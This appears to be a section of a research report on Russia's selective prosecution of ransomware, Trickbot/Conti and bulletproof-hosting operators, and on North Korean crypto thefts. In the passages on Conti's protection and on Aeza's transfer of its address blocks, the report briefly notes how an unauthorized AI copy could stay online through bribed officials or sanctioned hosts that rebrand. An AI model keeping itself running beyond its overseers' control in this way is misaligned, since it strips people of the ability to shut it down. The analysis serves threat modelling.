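A military court in St. Petersburg gave the first four slightly shorter sentences than prosecutors wanted. They had asked for up to six and a half years, according to Greig's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*. The court convicted all four of the payments offense, and also convicted Puzyrevsky and Khansvyarov of using and distributing malware, according to an article reposted in MalwareTips' *Four REvil Ransomware Members Sentenced in Rare Russian Cybercrime Convictions*.

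The other four came before the city's Dzerzhinsky District Court on June 23, 2025, according to Stahie's *Four REvil Hackers Freed After Time Served in Russian Custody* (2025). They admitted guilt, and the court convicted them of trafficking in stolen payment data and using malicious software for card fraud, mainly against Americans. It then released them for time served, after nearly three and a half years in detention. It confiscated two BMWs, 51.8 million rubles and $497,000 from Bessonov and a Mercedes from Korotaev, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025).

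No Russian court convicted any of the eight for the attacks on Colonial, JBS or Kaseya. Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian REvil affiliate whom American prosecutors had charged over the Kaseya attack, and Poland extradited him. An American court sentenced him to 13 years in May 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*. Russia still treated the REvil defendants more harshly than those in the RBS WorldPay case, who received suspended sentences.

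### Why Russia made the arrests

The talks may have been working until the war ended them. Russia reportedly began receiving American files by September, and investigators would have needed some months to turn them into warrants, so a raid in January is not suspiciously late. Russia also kept the men in custody after the Americans had left the talks and imposed sanctions over the invasion. It is hard to see why Russia would have held some of them for three more years if the arrests had been only a bargaining move.

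But the Americans had reportedly sent files on Evil Corp too, and its leaders stayed free. Yevgeniy Polyanin, a Russian whom American prosecutors publicly charged in November 2021 with REvil attacks, also stayed free. The Daily Mail traced him to a $380,000 house in Siberia, and Zero Day reported that the police there apparently left him alone. He was still wanted in June 2025. If Russia was acting on the American information, it did so selectively.

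The main evidence that Russia timed the arrests to the Ukraine crisis is their date. Some observers thought the FSB could have made the arrests months earlier, according to Nextgov's *Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker* (2022). The investigation could still have been real, since officials could have prepared the case in the autumn and waited for a useful moment to announce it. The White House's denial is weak evidence, because the official who gave it claimed no knowledge of the Kremlin's motives.

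Or Russia may have arrested these men because it could spare them. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Restraining Russian Ransomware* (2022) describes them as lower-level hackers and the arrests as mainly "political theater". REvil had already shut down, and no public evidence ties it to the security services as closely as Evil Corp is tied to them. The earlier cooperation had also failed when it reached people who worked for the state. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told SC Media that criminal gangs served too many purposes for Moscow to clamp down on them. He said they annoyed Western countries, for example, and made it easier to disguise a state attack as ordinary ransomware.

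The 14 men were probably not all minor figures. The authorities saw Puzyrevsky as the group's leader, and the White House believed that one of the men had attacked Colonial. But Puzyrevsky was convicted of payment offenses and malware, which does not establish what he did in the ransomware business.

The best explanation for Russia's choice of suspects is that they were expendable, since it left alone the people with known protection. The other two explanations could also be true, because Russia could have responded to a real request by arresting people it did not need, and picked January because of Ukraine.

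The dates in the FSB's case file would help settle the question of timing. If investigators asked for warrants soon after the American files arrived, the talks probably mattered more than the crisis. If they had the evidence ready in October and did nothing until January, the arrests look more like a gesture. The American requests would show whether Russia arrested everyone it could find or passed over men with protectors, and any unanswered Russian letters from early 2022 would support the complaint about missing evidence. It would also help to know whether any of the 14, including the six who were not tried with the others, worked for the security services before or after their arrest.

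Khramov said in December 2025 that cooperation could resume under the 1999 treaty if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025). The United States could test that offer by sending Russian prosecutors the evidence they said they lacked and asking them to charge Polyanin.

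## Conti and Trickbot: wanted in Europe, at large in Russia

Conti, one of the largest ransomware gangs of its time, grew out of an older group called Trickbot. If their own messages are true, the leaders of both groups had several contacts in the Russian security services, whereas REvil's members had no publicly known close ties there. Germany has named the man it believes led both Conti and Trickbot and is seeking his arrest, but he probably lives in Moscow. It is less clear whether the Russian government decided to protect these men or individual officials did.

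### A business with a payroll

Trickbot dates from 2016. According to SecurityWeek, it probably infected millions of computers, stealing passwords and bank details and opening the way for other malicious software. Members of the same gang developed Conti, which appeared in July 2020 as the successor to the ransomware Ryuk. *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks* (Nershi and Grossman, 2022) counts more than 1,000 Conti victims in a little under two years. One was Ireland's health service, where the attack disrupted hospitals across the country.

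Nershi and Grossman cite an estimate that Conti took in $180 million. *Money Over Morals* (2023), which traced bitcoin payments, identified over $80 million in likely ransoms to Conti and its predecessor. Tracing finds only payments to addresses that researchers can link to the gang, so the true total is probably higher.

On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti declared its support for the Russian government and promised to attack anyone who attacked Russia. Its leaders soon softened the statement, but a Ukrainian member gave the gang's chat logs to a security researcher, who published them. Conti disbanded later that year.

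The logs show that Conti had 65 to 100 members, including recruiters, testers and managers, and paid its coders $1,000 to $2,500 a month. The recruiters searched ordinary job sites and usually didn't tell applicants that the work was illegal. The boss called himself Stern, and a manager called Mango reported to him.

The Intercept (2022) found that the leak seemed to include only some chat rooms and that some messages could be translated in more than one way. Researchers have also used different parts of the leak. Nershi and Grossman describe over 60,000 messages beginning in January 2021, while Sadewo, Bright and colleagues analyzed 95,134 messages going back to June 2020.

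### Contacts with the intelligence services

The messages document what members told each other. A member's claim that an intelligence officer asked for something is hearsay, and he may have been boasting. Other conclusions are inferences by outsiders. The main items, mostly from Recorded Future and from Nershi and Grossman, vary in strength:

- Mango and Stern discussed an FSB request to hack Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists that had looked into the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. They agreed because they were "patriots". The conversation is documented, but the FSB's request is hearsay. Nershi and Grossman write that Conti later handed over stolen documents, whereas Recorded Future says only that it "supposedly" targeted Bellingcat's members for the FSB.
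- Conti broke into Academi, an American military contractor once called Blackwater, in July 2020. The chats document the break-in. Recorded Future infers that the Russian government received files from it, but could not tell whether anyone had ordered the attack.
- A senior member called Professor knew that his "paying" contacts in the foreign intelligence service, the SVR, wanted material on COVID-19. This is hearsay, and the word "paying" is ambiguous. Recorded Future infers that he was either an SVR informant or bribing its officers so that he would not be arrested.
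- Professor also provided a list for military intelligence, the GRU, to review. The chats document the list, but the theory that it named earlier victims for the GRU to attack again is speculation.
- A government insider told Stern that Russian police had reopened a case against the gang at American request. The insider assured him that the investigation would not be serious but advised him to "lay low" for at least ten days. This is hearsay too, though it fits PIR Center's account of the American files on Trickbot.

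The insider's warning matters more than the spying for judging whether the state tolerated the gang. If it is true, an official knew about the gang and the American complaint and told the gang's leader not to worry.

These messages are better evidence than the British agency's account of the state giving Evil Corp tasks, because anyone can read them and dispute the translation. But they don't show that Conti took orders from the state. Nershi and Grossman conclude that it was an independent criminal business that did the state occasional favors and got safety from prosecution in return.

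### Ransomware before elections

Nershi and Grossman also looked for a pattern in the choice of victims, because chats from one gang can't show whether Russian ransomware in general follows the state's interests. They collected data on 4,194 victims that 55 gangs listed on their websites between May 2019 and May 2022. Eight of the gangs were based in Russia and accounted for 1,910 of the victims. The other 47, which served as the comparison group, were based elsewhere or had no known location, so they may include some Russian gangs.

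The researchers counted daily attacks in the six countries with the most victims: the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France and Italy. All except Britain held a national election between February 2020 and April 2022. The researchers used a regression to compare the days before an election with other days, controlling for each country's usual level of attacks and for monthly changes common to all six.

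| Period before the election | Extra attacks per day, Russia-based gangs | Extra attacks per day, other gangs | Higher chance of any attack that day, Russia-based gangs | Higher chance of any attack that day, other gangs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.27 | 0.21 | 7 points | 5 points |
| Two months | 0.41 | 0.22 | 10 points | 3 points |
| Three months | 0.42 | 0.17 | 9 points | 1 point |

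The increases are statistically significant for Russia-based gangs but not for other gangs. A figure of 0.42 means roughly one extra attack every two and a half days. Nershi and Grossman describe it as a 41.6 percent increase in the chance of an attack, but it comes from a regression on the number of attacks. They tested the chance of any attack separately and found the smaller effects shown in the last two columns.

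The contrast between the two kinds of gang is less clear than it looks. Separate regressions for each give similar estimates for the last month before an election (0.27 and 0.21). The data also cover only five elections. Canada and Germany voted within a week of each other, and Italy's was a presidential election, in which members of parliament and regional delegates vote, not the public.

The United States had 59 percent of the Russia-based gangs' victims, so a surge of attacks there in a single autumn could account for much of the result. In the fall of 2020, Conti hackers were preparing to attack some 400 hospitals, according to The Record's *Inside Conti leaks*. Those attacks could have raised the count before the presidential election even if none of the hackers cared about the vote.

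Nershi and Grossman then asked which kinds of victims accounted for the increase. If Russia wanted to disrupt the voting, attacks on government bodies should have risen, but they rose only slightly. Attacks on media, finance, energy and utilities, which might have caused general chaos, fell. Most of the increase was among other organizations. Nershi and Grossman take this as tentative support for a "spillover" effect, in which hackers who break into networks for the state before an election use the same methods to make money for themselves.

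Spillover would require the gangs to have ties to the state, but not an order to use ransomware. The study has no data on instructions, so it cannot show that anyone in Moscow directed the attacks. The researchers also expected Russia-based gangs to attack richer companies, because they thought state connections gave these gangs more resources, but they found no such difference.

### Operation Endgame

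With Operation Endgame, European and American police began publicly targeting the Trickbot network's tools and members together. The first round, in May 2024, targeted loaders such as IcedID, SmokeLoader and Bumblebee, which infect a computer and then install other malicious software. According to heise online's *Operation Endgame*, the authorities issued ten international arrest warrants and made four arrests. Germany sought seven people it suspected of belonging to Trickbot. The police also released videos addressed to the hackers, partly to frighten them into coming forward with information.

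The second round ran from May 19 to 22, 2025, and its targets included successors to programs that police had taken down a year earlier. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) reports that authorities from seven countries took more than 300 servers offline, identified 37 suspects and obtained 20 arrest warrants. Germany arranged to put 18 suspects on the EU's Most Wanted list. According to heise online's *Operation Endgame 2.0*, all 18 were Russian citizens and alleged members of Trickbot or Qakbot, another malware group.

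One of them was Vitaly Kovalev. The authorities had announced charges and sanctions against him and other Trickbot members in 2023, when they thought he was a senior figure. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, now said he was Stern, the leader of both Trickbot and Conti. BleepingComputer reported that Interpol had issued a red notice for him, which asks police around the world to find a suspect. The Guardian's *Russian-led cybercrime network dismantled in global operation* (2025) said he was believed to live in Moscow, where several companies are registered in his name.

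No court has tested the BKA's identification. The evidence that Kovalev worked with the FSB is weaker still. In leaked chats from a later gang, Black Basta, a Qakbot developer called Chuck claimed that Trickbot's leader, "Bentley", was linked to the FSB. Recorded Future identifies Bentley as Kovalev, but its list of aliases gives the name to both Kovalev and another wanted man, Maksim Galochkin, so Chuck may have meant Galochkin.

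Endgame continued after the second round. On November 12, 2026, Europol announced that police in nine countries had seized 235 servers and 257 domains (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). One target was StealC, a password-stealing program that police had already hit in June. The Dutch police have watched for new StealC servers ever since, according to their *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026). They also acted against the main suspect behind Gootloader, another of the targeted programs.

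### Detentions in Russia, prison abroad

Russia has detained a few members of the network. Germany put Fyodor Andreev, an alleged Trickbot member known as Angelo, on its wanted list in May 2024, and Russian media reported his arrest in July. Recorded Future's timeline of Russian police actions lists no trial or sentence for him. In September 2024, Russian authorities held a Conti member called Bio for an unknown period. That month, a Conti member told an associate that he was out of custody.

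The company interprets these short detentions as a way to relieve foreign pressure without damaging the gang. So few cases are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the company thinks other arrests went unreported. Some hackers evidently took the danger of arrest seriously. After a REvil-related arrest in November 2023, members of Black Basta wiped the cryptocurrency wallets and other data they had shared with the arrested man.

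Four of the men on the 2025 list were alleged Trickbot members: Kovalev, Galochkin, Iskander Sharafetdinov and Mikhail Tsarev, whom the police identify as Mango. As of October 2025, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of them, and no arrest appears to have been reported since.

Members caught outside Russia have gone to prison. In September 2026 an American court sentenced Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian, to four years for his part in Conti, according to the US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy* (2026). Two months earlier, an Armenian extradited from Ukraine pleaded guilty to a Ryuk ransomware charge, Muncaster (2026) reports in *Hacker Extradited from Ukraine Pleads Guilty to Ryuk Ransomware Charge*.

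German police are also seeking Oleg Nefedov, a Russian whom they named in January 2026 as the alleged head of Black Basta. CyberScoop reports that he may have previously belonged to Conti and probably lives in Russia.

Russia says publicly that it cooperates when asked properly, both in Putin's 2021 remarks and in later complaints about missing REvil evidence. But Putin spoke before the Conti chats leaked, and neither his remarks nor the complaints address the German warrants or the intelligence contacts described in the chats.

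### Policy or corruption

Recorded Future argues that Russia protects hackers who are useful to the state and sacrifices those who aren't. Several explanations that assume less deliberate action by the state also fit some of the evidence.

Kovalev is safe from extradition while he stays in Russia, as PYMNTS's *Hacking Ringleader ‘Stern’ Identified by Law Enforcement* notes, citing Wired. But as with Evil Corp's leaders, that doesn't explain why Russia hasn't tried him itself.

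Russian police may also have little reason to investigate crimes without Russian victims, and the gangs try to avoid having any. Nershi and Grossman reproduce a list of 17 keyboard settings, including Russian, Kazakh and Syrian Arabic, that made one malicious program shut down if it found any of them. Yet the police do sometimes respond to foreigners. Andreev was arrested two months after the German notice, and Stern's informant said the police had reopened their case because the Americans asked.

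Investigators may have been afraid to go further. In September 2021 the FSB arrested Ilya Sachkov, the founder of the security company Group-IB, for treason. He had criticized the government's attitude to cybercrime and suggested that the FSB was protecting Evil Corp's leader, according to Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 2.0* (2023). The charge reportedly concerned a different matter dating from 2014, but a detective could easily have taken the arrest as a warning, even without an order to drop a case.

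There is also some evidence of bribery. In January 2025 the government seized $10 million in bitcoin from a former officer of the Investigative Committee, one of Russia's main investigating agencies, in a bribery case connected to the leaders of a criminal forum called Infraud. Recorded Future describes such payments as part of the trade, and cites a researcher who says a member of parliament flew privately to Dubai with members of Conti. The company infers that he was protecting them, but traveling together doesn't prove it.

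Rivalry between agencies might explain the short detentions. Some Conti members thought the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic toward ransomware and that the police sided with the Americans. One agency could then have arrested a hacker and another got him released, although no public evidence shows this happening to a Conti member. The Investigative Committee, not the FSB, led the raids on the payment firm Cryptex.

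Conti is a poor test of these explanations because its leaders had money, contacts and useful information. They would have stayed free whether Russia had a policy of protecting useful hackers or its officials were taking bribes. Recorded Future's best argument for a policy is that Russia raided money launderers, who could presumably also pay bribes but had less intelligence to offer. However, the raids could also reflect which agency was in charge.

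The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that some officials probably helped Conti's leaders and nobody above them stopped it. Senior officials almost certainly knew about Kovalev after the German notices, so leaving him alone counts as tolerance even if nobody adopted a policy. Similarly, an unauthorized AI copy might stay online in a country whose government had never decided to shelter it, if the copy or the person running it could pay a few well-placed officials.

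## Cryptex and Aeza: payment and hosting firms that Russia did raid

While Conti's leaders stayed free, Russian investigators raided two businesses that served cybercriminals, the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex in 2024 and the server rental company Aeza in 2025. Recorded Future cites such raids as evidence that protection depends on usefulness to the state, but one of these two supports that argument better than the other. The arrests at Aeza also had little practical effect, because the network kept running, partly under other companies' names.

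### Nearly 100 arrests in a week

Cryptex was registered in St. Vincent and the Grenadines but operated in Russia. It received more than $51.2 million in ransomware proceeds, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Coordinated Actions Against Illicit Russian Virtual Currency Exchanges*. Sergey Ivanov, the man behind it, had allegedly laundered money for about 20 years. He was also associated with another exchange, PM2BTC, and with UAPS, which processed payments for online shops selling stolen data.

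In September 2024, American and Dutch authorities moved against all three services as part of Operation Endgame, seizing web domains and servers. American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Ivanov, the Treasury sanctioned him and Cryptex, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. The Treasury's financial crimes unit found that nearly half of PM2BTC's exchange activity was linked to crime and barred financial institutions from certain transfers involving the exchange.

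About a week later, on October 2, Russia's Investigative Committee announced it had opened a case against Cryptex and UAPS. It claimed to have arrested nearly 100 people and seized rubles worth $16 million, along with vehicles and property. In December, Ivanov was in pretrial detention and at least two other suspects were under house arrest.

Investigators could hardly have identified the members of the business, found them in several regions and established legal grounds for detaining them in a week. Recorded Future concludes that the authorities had been tracking the group for some time, and a user of a criminal forum thought so too. If they were right, Russian officials knew about the business while it was still operating. Recorded Future also suggests that Russia had a case ready to use once foreign pressure made action worthwhile.

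The speed of the arrests doesn't prove that, however. Police conducting an ordinary investigation would also have had to hurry once the Americans seized the servers, because the suspects then had good reason to flee or destroy records. In its announcement, the U.S. Treasury mentioned general pressure on Russia to act against cybercriminals, but no request about Ivanov. The theory of a case held in reserve would be much stronger if we knew that the Committee had had enough evidence to arrest him months earlier.

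Some criminals seem to have taken the raid seriously. Recorded Future found that some users of the Korovka forum were surprised that the Russian police had acted at all, and that several members of another forum, Verified, hesitated to use similar payment services.

### Aeza and the drug market

Aeza is a bulletproof hosting firm founded in St. Petersburg in 2021. Its customers included the ransomware gang BianLian and the makers of several infostealers (programs that collect passwords and other personal data from infected computers), according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. But Russia arrested its founders, Arseny Penzev and Yuri Bozoyan, over a different customer, BlackSprut, an online market that sold drugs to Russians.

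The case began when an undercover Moscow police officer bought 4.19 grams of mephedrone, a stimulant, from someone connected to BlackSprut, according to *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs* by Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that investigates online disinformation. Investigators then searched Aeza's office, and the authorities detained six people, including both founders. Aeza had reportedly hosted the BlackSprut market for two years and protected its site against attacks meant to overload it.

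Sources disagree about who raided Aeza. Recorded Future (2025) attributes the raid to the FSB in a separate study of the companies that connect such hosts to the internet. Qurium, citing the St. Petersburg newspaper Fontanka, describes a search by the Investigative Committee and about thirty police officers. If Fontanka is right, the Investigative Committee led the raids on both Cryptex and Aeza.

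BlackSprut had been easy to notice. An electronic billboard in Moscow advertised it in February 2023 (Vejnbender, 2025, *From Darknet to Disinfo*). Penzev told journalists that the market was a reseller's customer and that Aeza had ended the contract after many complaints.

The arrests did not close either business. Aeza announced that it would appoint a new general director and change nothing else of significance. Its third owner, Igor Knyazev, took over. In the following days, only about a dozen of the firm's several hundred blocks of internet addresses went back to their former owner, and Qurium saw no other major change. BlackSprut handled $1.85 billion in transactions between January and September 2025, most of it after the arrests.

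Penzev and Bozoyan had been through a similar change at MskHost, an earlier hosting firm where they worked together. MskHost supposedly shut down after it was hacked in 2021, but according to Qurium it continued as Cloud Solutions. Aeza had also used two other names before adopting its current one in November 2022.

### How a hosting firm moves its addresses

A server needs an internet address so that other computers can reach it. Hosting firms hold these addresses in blocks, and a regional registry records who holds each block. RIPE NCC is the registry for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. A network must also announce to other networks that it can deliver traffic for the block. Most hosting firms depend on a larger carrier to pass on those announcements and carry the traffic.

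A host can therefore move an address block to a new company without moving any machines. It changes the name in the registry, has the new company's network announce the block and finds a carrier willing to connect that network. Customers can keep the same servers and addresses, so an AI copy running on one of those servers might not have to move either.

Aeza began doing this within hours of its designation by the United States on July 1, 2025:

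1. On the evening of July 1, a Belgrade company called Smart Digital Ideas received its own entry in RIPE's database. Within 24 hours of the sanctions, Aeza began moving its American address resources to it.
2. On July 3, Recorded Future's researchers noticed a British company, Hypercore, whose infrastructure was directly linked to Aeza. The next day a block of 256 addresses passed to it from Smart Digital Ideas, which had held the block for a single day.
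3. On July 7, Smart Digital Ideas got its own network number. The sponsor of the application was Aeza International, Aeza's British branch, which was already under American sanctions.
4. From July 20, the security company Silent Push saw blocks leaving Aeza's main network for one that Hypercore operated.

The Serbian business register dates Smart Digital Ideas to October 2022, according to Detektor's *Beogradska veza vijecnik AfD-a pomagao ruskoj mrezi kibernetickog kriminala* (2026). Recorded Future describes the company as registered only hours after the sanctions, but that is true only of its entry in the address database. Its founder was Andreas Maul, a Kazakh-born German who later became a town councillor for the far-right party Alternative for Germany. He did not answer the reporters' questions. Aeza was therefore able to use a company that was almost three years old, although it is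 unclear whether anyone founded it for that purpose.

Control of the IP addresses may have changed less than the registered names suggest. Detektor reports that the same Moscow hosting provider, Qwarta, had administrative control of the registry records of both Aeza and Smart Digital Ideas. This is stronger evidence of a connection than shared IP addresses alone, because unrelated hosts can end up using the same ones. The founder of another hosting firm at the same Belgrade address told the reporters that hosts often lease the cheapest blocks they can get from brokers, including blocks previously used for crime.

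Britain sanctioned Aeza International in September 2025 for providing internet services to Russian disinformation campaigns. In November the United States sanctioned Datavice, a firm in Uzbekistan, and two European companies, Smart Digital Ideas and Hypercore. The European companies had by then held Aeza's IP addresses for more than four months.

The later sanctions may have hurt the Serbian company. Serbia's central bank says the company has been unable to access its bank deposits since December 2025, but gave no reason. The company has no registered employees.

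Aeza was also hard to cut off through its carriers. In 2024 a British firm, DataCamp, ended its contract with Aeza, which then turned to aurologic in Germany. When Recorded Future published its study in November 2025, aurologic was still carrying about half of Aeza International's address blocks. The head of aurologic said that Aeza's Russian company was not his contractual customer and that his firm followed German law. The European Union had not sanctioned Aeza as of December 2025.

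A later investigation by Qurium, *Sanctioned, Still Connected*, gives the best picture of the network's growth. In late 2022 Aeza's main network had about 6,400 addresses. By September 2026, Aeza International and a related company called NetCrafters together used more than 137,000, according to Antipov's (2026) summary, *Семь бед — один ребрендинг*. Eleven legal entities held over two thirds of them. The network clearly survived, although some of this growth came before the sanctions and not all of the addresses serve criminals.

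Less is known about where customers' money went. BTW Media's *Aeza Group LLC and the cash flow test behind local network reliability* notes that Aeza's terms of service name the Russian company, so at least some customers may still pay a firm in Russia, beyond the direct reach of an American asset freeze. But Security Affairs' *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops* reports that the United States sanctioned Ilya Zakirov for setting up front companies and payment channels to hide Aeza's activities, so the billing arrangements could have changed while the published terms stayed the same.

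### Other firms under pressure

Other governments have had similar trouble suppressing hosting firms. Stark Industries appeared two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and became a frequent source of cyberattacks and disinformation. The European Union sanctioned its Moldovan owners, the brothers Yuri and Ivan Neculiti, in May 2025. News of the plan had come out about 12 days earlier, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025), and the brothers moved many of their internet addresses to a new Moldovan company.

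Stark's services were also rebranded under a Dutch company, WorkTitans. KrebsOnSecurity says this happened just before the sanctions, but it dates the change to June 24, about a month after them. Employees of MIRhosting, a Dutch provider that had long connected Stark to the internet, appeared to be managing the new company. The European sanctions did not mention MIRhosting, whose head had said in 2024 that Stark was just one of its many clients.

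Two Russian hosts have also come under sanctions from the United States, Britain and Australia:

- Zservers allegedly supported LockBit's ransomware attacks, according to The Record's *Russian bulletproof hosting service Zservers sanctioned by US for LockBit coordination*. The three countries acted in February 2025, and Britain also sanctioned XHOST, which The Moscow Times' *US, UK and Australia Sanction Russian Cyber Firm Zservers Over Ransomware Attacks* (2025) describes as a British front company.
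- Media Land allegedly provided essential services to ransomware gangs, according to Cyprus Mail's *US, UK and Australia sanction Russian cyber firms over ransomware links* (2025). The countries sanctioned it in November 2025, and the American list included three of its leaders and three sister companies.

European police took down the infrastructure of First VPN Service in May 2026 with help from the FBI, and the United States sanctioned the service and its administrator, Dmytro Rashevskyi, in July, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026). Ransomware gangs had used the VPN to hide their locations by sending their traffic through other servers. Unlike Aeza, which still had a network it could transfer to other companies when it was sanctioned, First VPN Service had already lost its infrastructure, though an administrator who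 remains free can usually rent more.

### Does protection follow usefulness?

To test Recorded Future's theory, it helps to compare the raids with Russia's treatment of other criminals. One more case is relevant. In October 2025, Russian police reportedly detained the suspected authors of Meduza, an infostealer that had used Aeza's servers, after an attack on a Russian institution. (The program has no connection with the news site of the same name.)

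| Case | Known or alleged service to the state | Main harm inside Russia | Russian response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil Corp | Espionage | None known | Leaders left free |
| Conti and Trickbot | Stolen documents | None known | A few short detentions, leaders left free |
| REvil | None known | None known | 14 detained after American requests |
| Cryptex | None known | None known | Nearly 100 arrests after American and Dutch action |
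| Aeza | Hosting for pro-Kremlin disinformation | Drug sales | Founders arrested, firm left running |
| Meduza infostealer | None known | Attack on an institution | Suspected authors reportedly detained |

The first four cases fit Recorded Future's theory well. All four groups faced foreign pressure, and Russia left alone the leaders of the two with reported ties to its intelligence services. But four cases is a small sample, and the evidence about what each group did for the state is uneven.

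Aeza is harder to explain because it provided servers for Doppelganger, a campaign that spread pro-Kremlin propaganda through copies of Western news sites, and for DDoSia, a pro-Russian hacking operation. Its founders should therefore have had better protection than most. Recorded Future could reply that Russia kept what it needed, because the company continued to operate without them. But then almost any result would fit the theory, since an arrest could be read as a sign that someone was expendable and a firm's survival as a sign that it was useful.

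Aeza may also have been less useful to the state than its work for Doppelganger suggests. When Russia began slowing down YouTube in 2024, the company promoted VPNs that bypassed the slowdown. Penzev also told journalists that Aeza would treat Russian opposition groups like any other customer. However, there is no evidence that either led to his arrest.

A simpler explanation is that he and Bozoyan were hosting a market that sold drugs to Russians. Harm to Russians would also explain the Meduza arrests, if the reports are right, and the earlier jailing of Lurk's leader. It cannot explain the action against Cryptex or REvil, whose known victims were mainly foreign, but foreign pressure can. The Aeza arrests came three months before the United States sanctioned the firm, so foreign sanctions cannot explain them, although Qurium had publicly linked Aeza to Doppelganger the previous July.

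The theory that usefulness protects criminals can also become circular. Recorded Future's framework treats a lack of serious punishment as a frequent sign of official tolerance or approval. If analysts then infer from that approval that a criminal must be useful, they cannot use his freedom as evidence for the theory. The Conti case avoids this problem because the group's chats are separate evidence of contact with the intelligence services. No Russian raid on Media Land or Zservers appears to have been reported, but the accusations against them concern ransomware, not work for the state, so they do not provide such separate evidence. The same is true of Polyanin, the REvil suspect whom police apparently left alone in Siberia.

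Recorded Future's view that Cryptex had little intelligence to offer is also partly an assumption. A business that had processed criminals' payments for years would have extensive records of who was paying whom, which an intelligence service might well want. Russia may have obtained those records through the raid, in which case Ivanov's usefulness could have been a reason to arrest him.

Recorded Future acknowledges that its account leaves out bribery and rivalry between agencies. It also sells threat intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in finding patterns that help clients predict what criminals and governments will do. The pattern may still hold, but the company wrongly cites suspended sentences for REvil members as a sign of Russian leniency. All eight who stood trial received prison terms.

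The theory better explains what happens once Russia has a reason to act. Hackers who attack only foreigners can usually stay free without being useful to the state. A connection with an intelligence service may help hackers when foreign governments demand action, but it may help less when the victims are Russian. To test this properly, researchers would need to rank groups by their documented services to the state before checking which ones Russia had raided, and include the many groups that nobody has accused of spying.

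## North Korea: hacking as a branch of the state

Analysts disagree about whether Russia protects hackers because they are useful to it, but there is little room for that disagreement about North Korea, where the hackers are state employees. The government trains them, directs them and takes the proceeds. Foreign governments therefore cannot stop the hacking by breaking a bargain between the state and independent criminals. When Biden asked Putin to act against ransomware gangs, Russia had people it could give up without losing much. To meet a similar request, Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, would have to dismantle part of his own intelligence service.

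### The hacking units

One of the fullest public accounts is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments including the United States, Japan and South Korea. DPRK is the abbreviation of North Korea's official name.

Most of the country's skilled hackers work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its main foreign intelligence agency. Security companies sort them into groups by their tools and methods, and often have several names for the same group. The press tends to call all of them the Lazarus Group. The MSMT places at least seven groups in one department of the agency, including these:

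- The 110 Research Institute probably has the most hackers, and much of its work is stealing money. One of its four groups broke into Sony Pictures in 2014 and took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. Two others, TraderTraitor and CryptoCore, grew out of a team that the agency formed in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency.
- The 63 Research Center mainly spies. Its Kimsuky group tricks officials, journalists and researchers into giving it access to their private documents. Another of its groups, Konni, has spied mostly on Russian officials and others involved in Russian foreign policy since at least 2012, even though Russia is one of North Korea's few friends.
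- Office 970 runs Andariel, the group behind a series of ransomware attacks on American hospitals.

Moranbong University supplies the agency with talented graduates, often from well-connected families. One of the eleven governments believes that Kim can probably communicate directly with the units carrying out major operations.

Readers can't check much of this, because many of the footnotes cite only "MSMT Participating State information". The MSMT also calls the lines of command complicated and overlapping, and it could not confirm who runs two of the groups it describes. But it has traced nearly all of the units to a ministry, a party body or the army. Nobody has done that for Conti, and the evidence for its links to Russian intelligence depends on what its members told each other.

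### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, hackers stole almost $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. Bybit held the coins for its customers in a digital wallet that required several employees to approve every transfer. The hackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose software Bybit used for these approvals. They then altered the web page that Bybit's employees saw, so the employees thought they were approving a routine transfer when they were giving the hackers control of the wallet.

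Five days later the FBI publicly blamed TraderTraitor. An independent investigator known as ZachXBT had already linked the theft to an earlier one at another exchange, Phemex, because the thieves had mixed coins from both. Cryptocurrency transfers appear on public ledgers called blockchains, so other people could check his work. His work showed that the same thieves had probably robbed both exchanges, but not who employed them. The public has to rely on the FBI for that, and the FBI did not publish its evidence.

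The hackers stole mostly ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Within about ten days they had exchanged it for other coins, mainly bitcoin, and spread the money over thousands of wallets. They did much of this through THORChain, a service with no central operator who could refuse a trade. In April 2025 Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, announced that less than 4 percent of the money, roughly $55 million, was frozen. Another 28 percent had "gone dark", and about 69 percent was still traceable, which meant investigators could follow it but could not take it back.

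### Binance, twenty months later

Around October 29, 2026, TraderTraitor stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, according to the FBI. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, calculates in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* that most of the money left within about 20 minutes. Binance closed for several days. By November 12 it had replaced everything its customers had lost, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*.

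The laundering was largely automated. The tracing company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds (Greig 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). A wallet could pass an exchange's check and receive stolen coins a few hours later.

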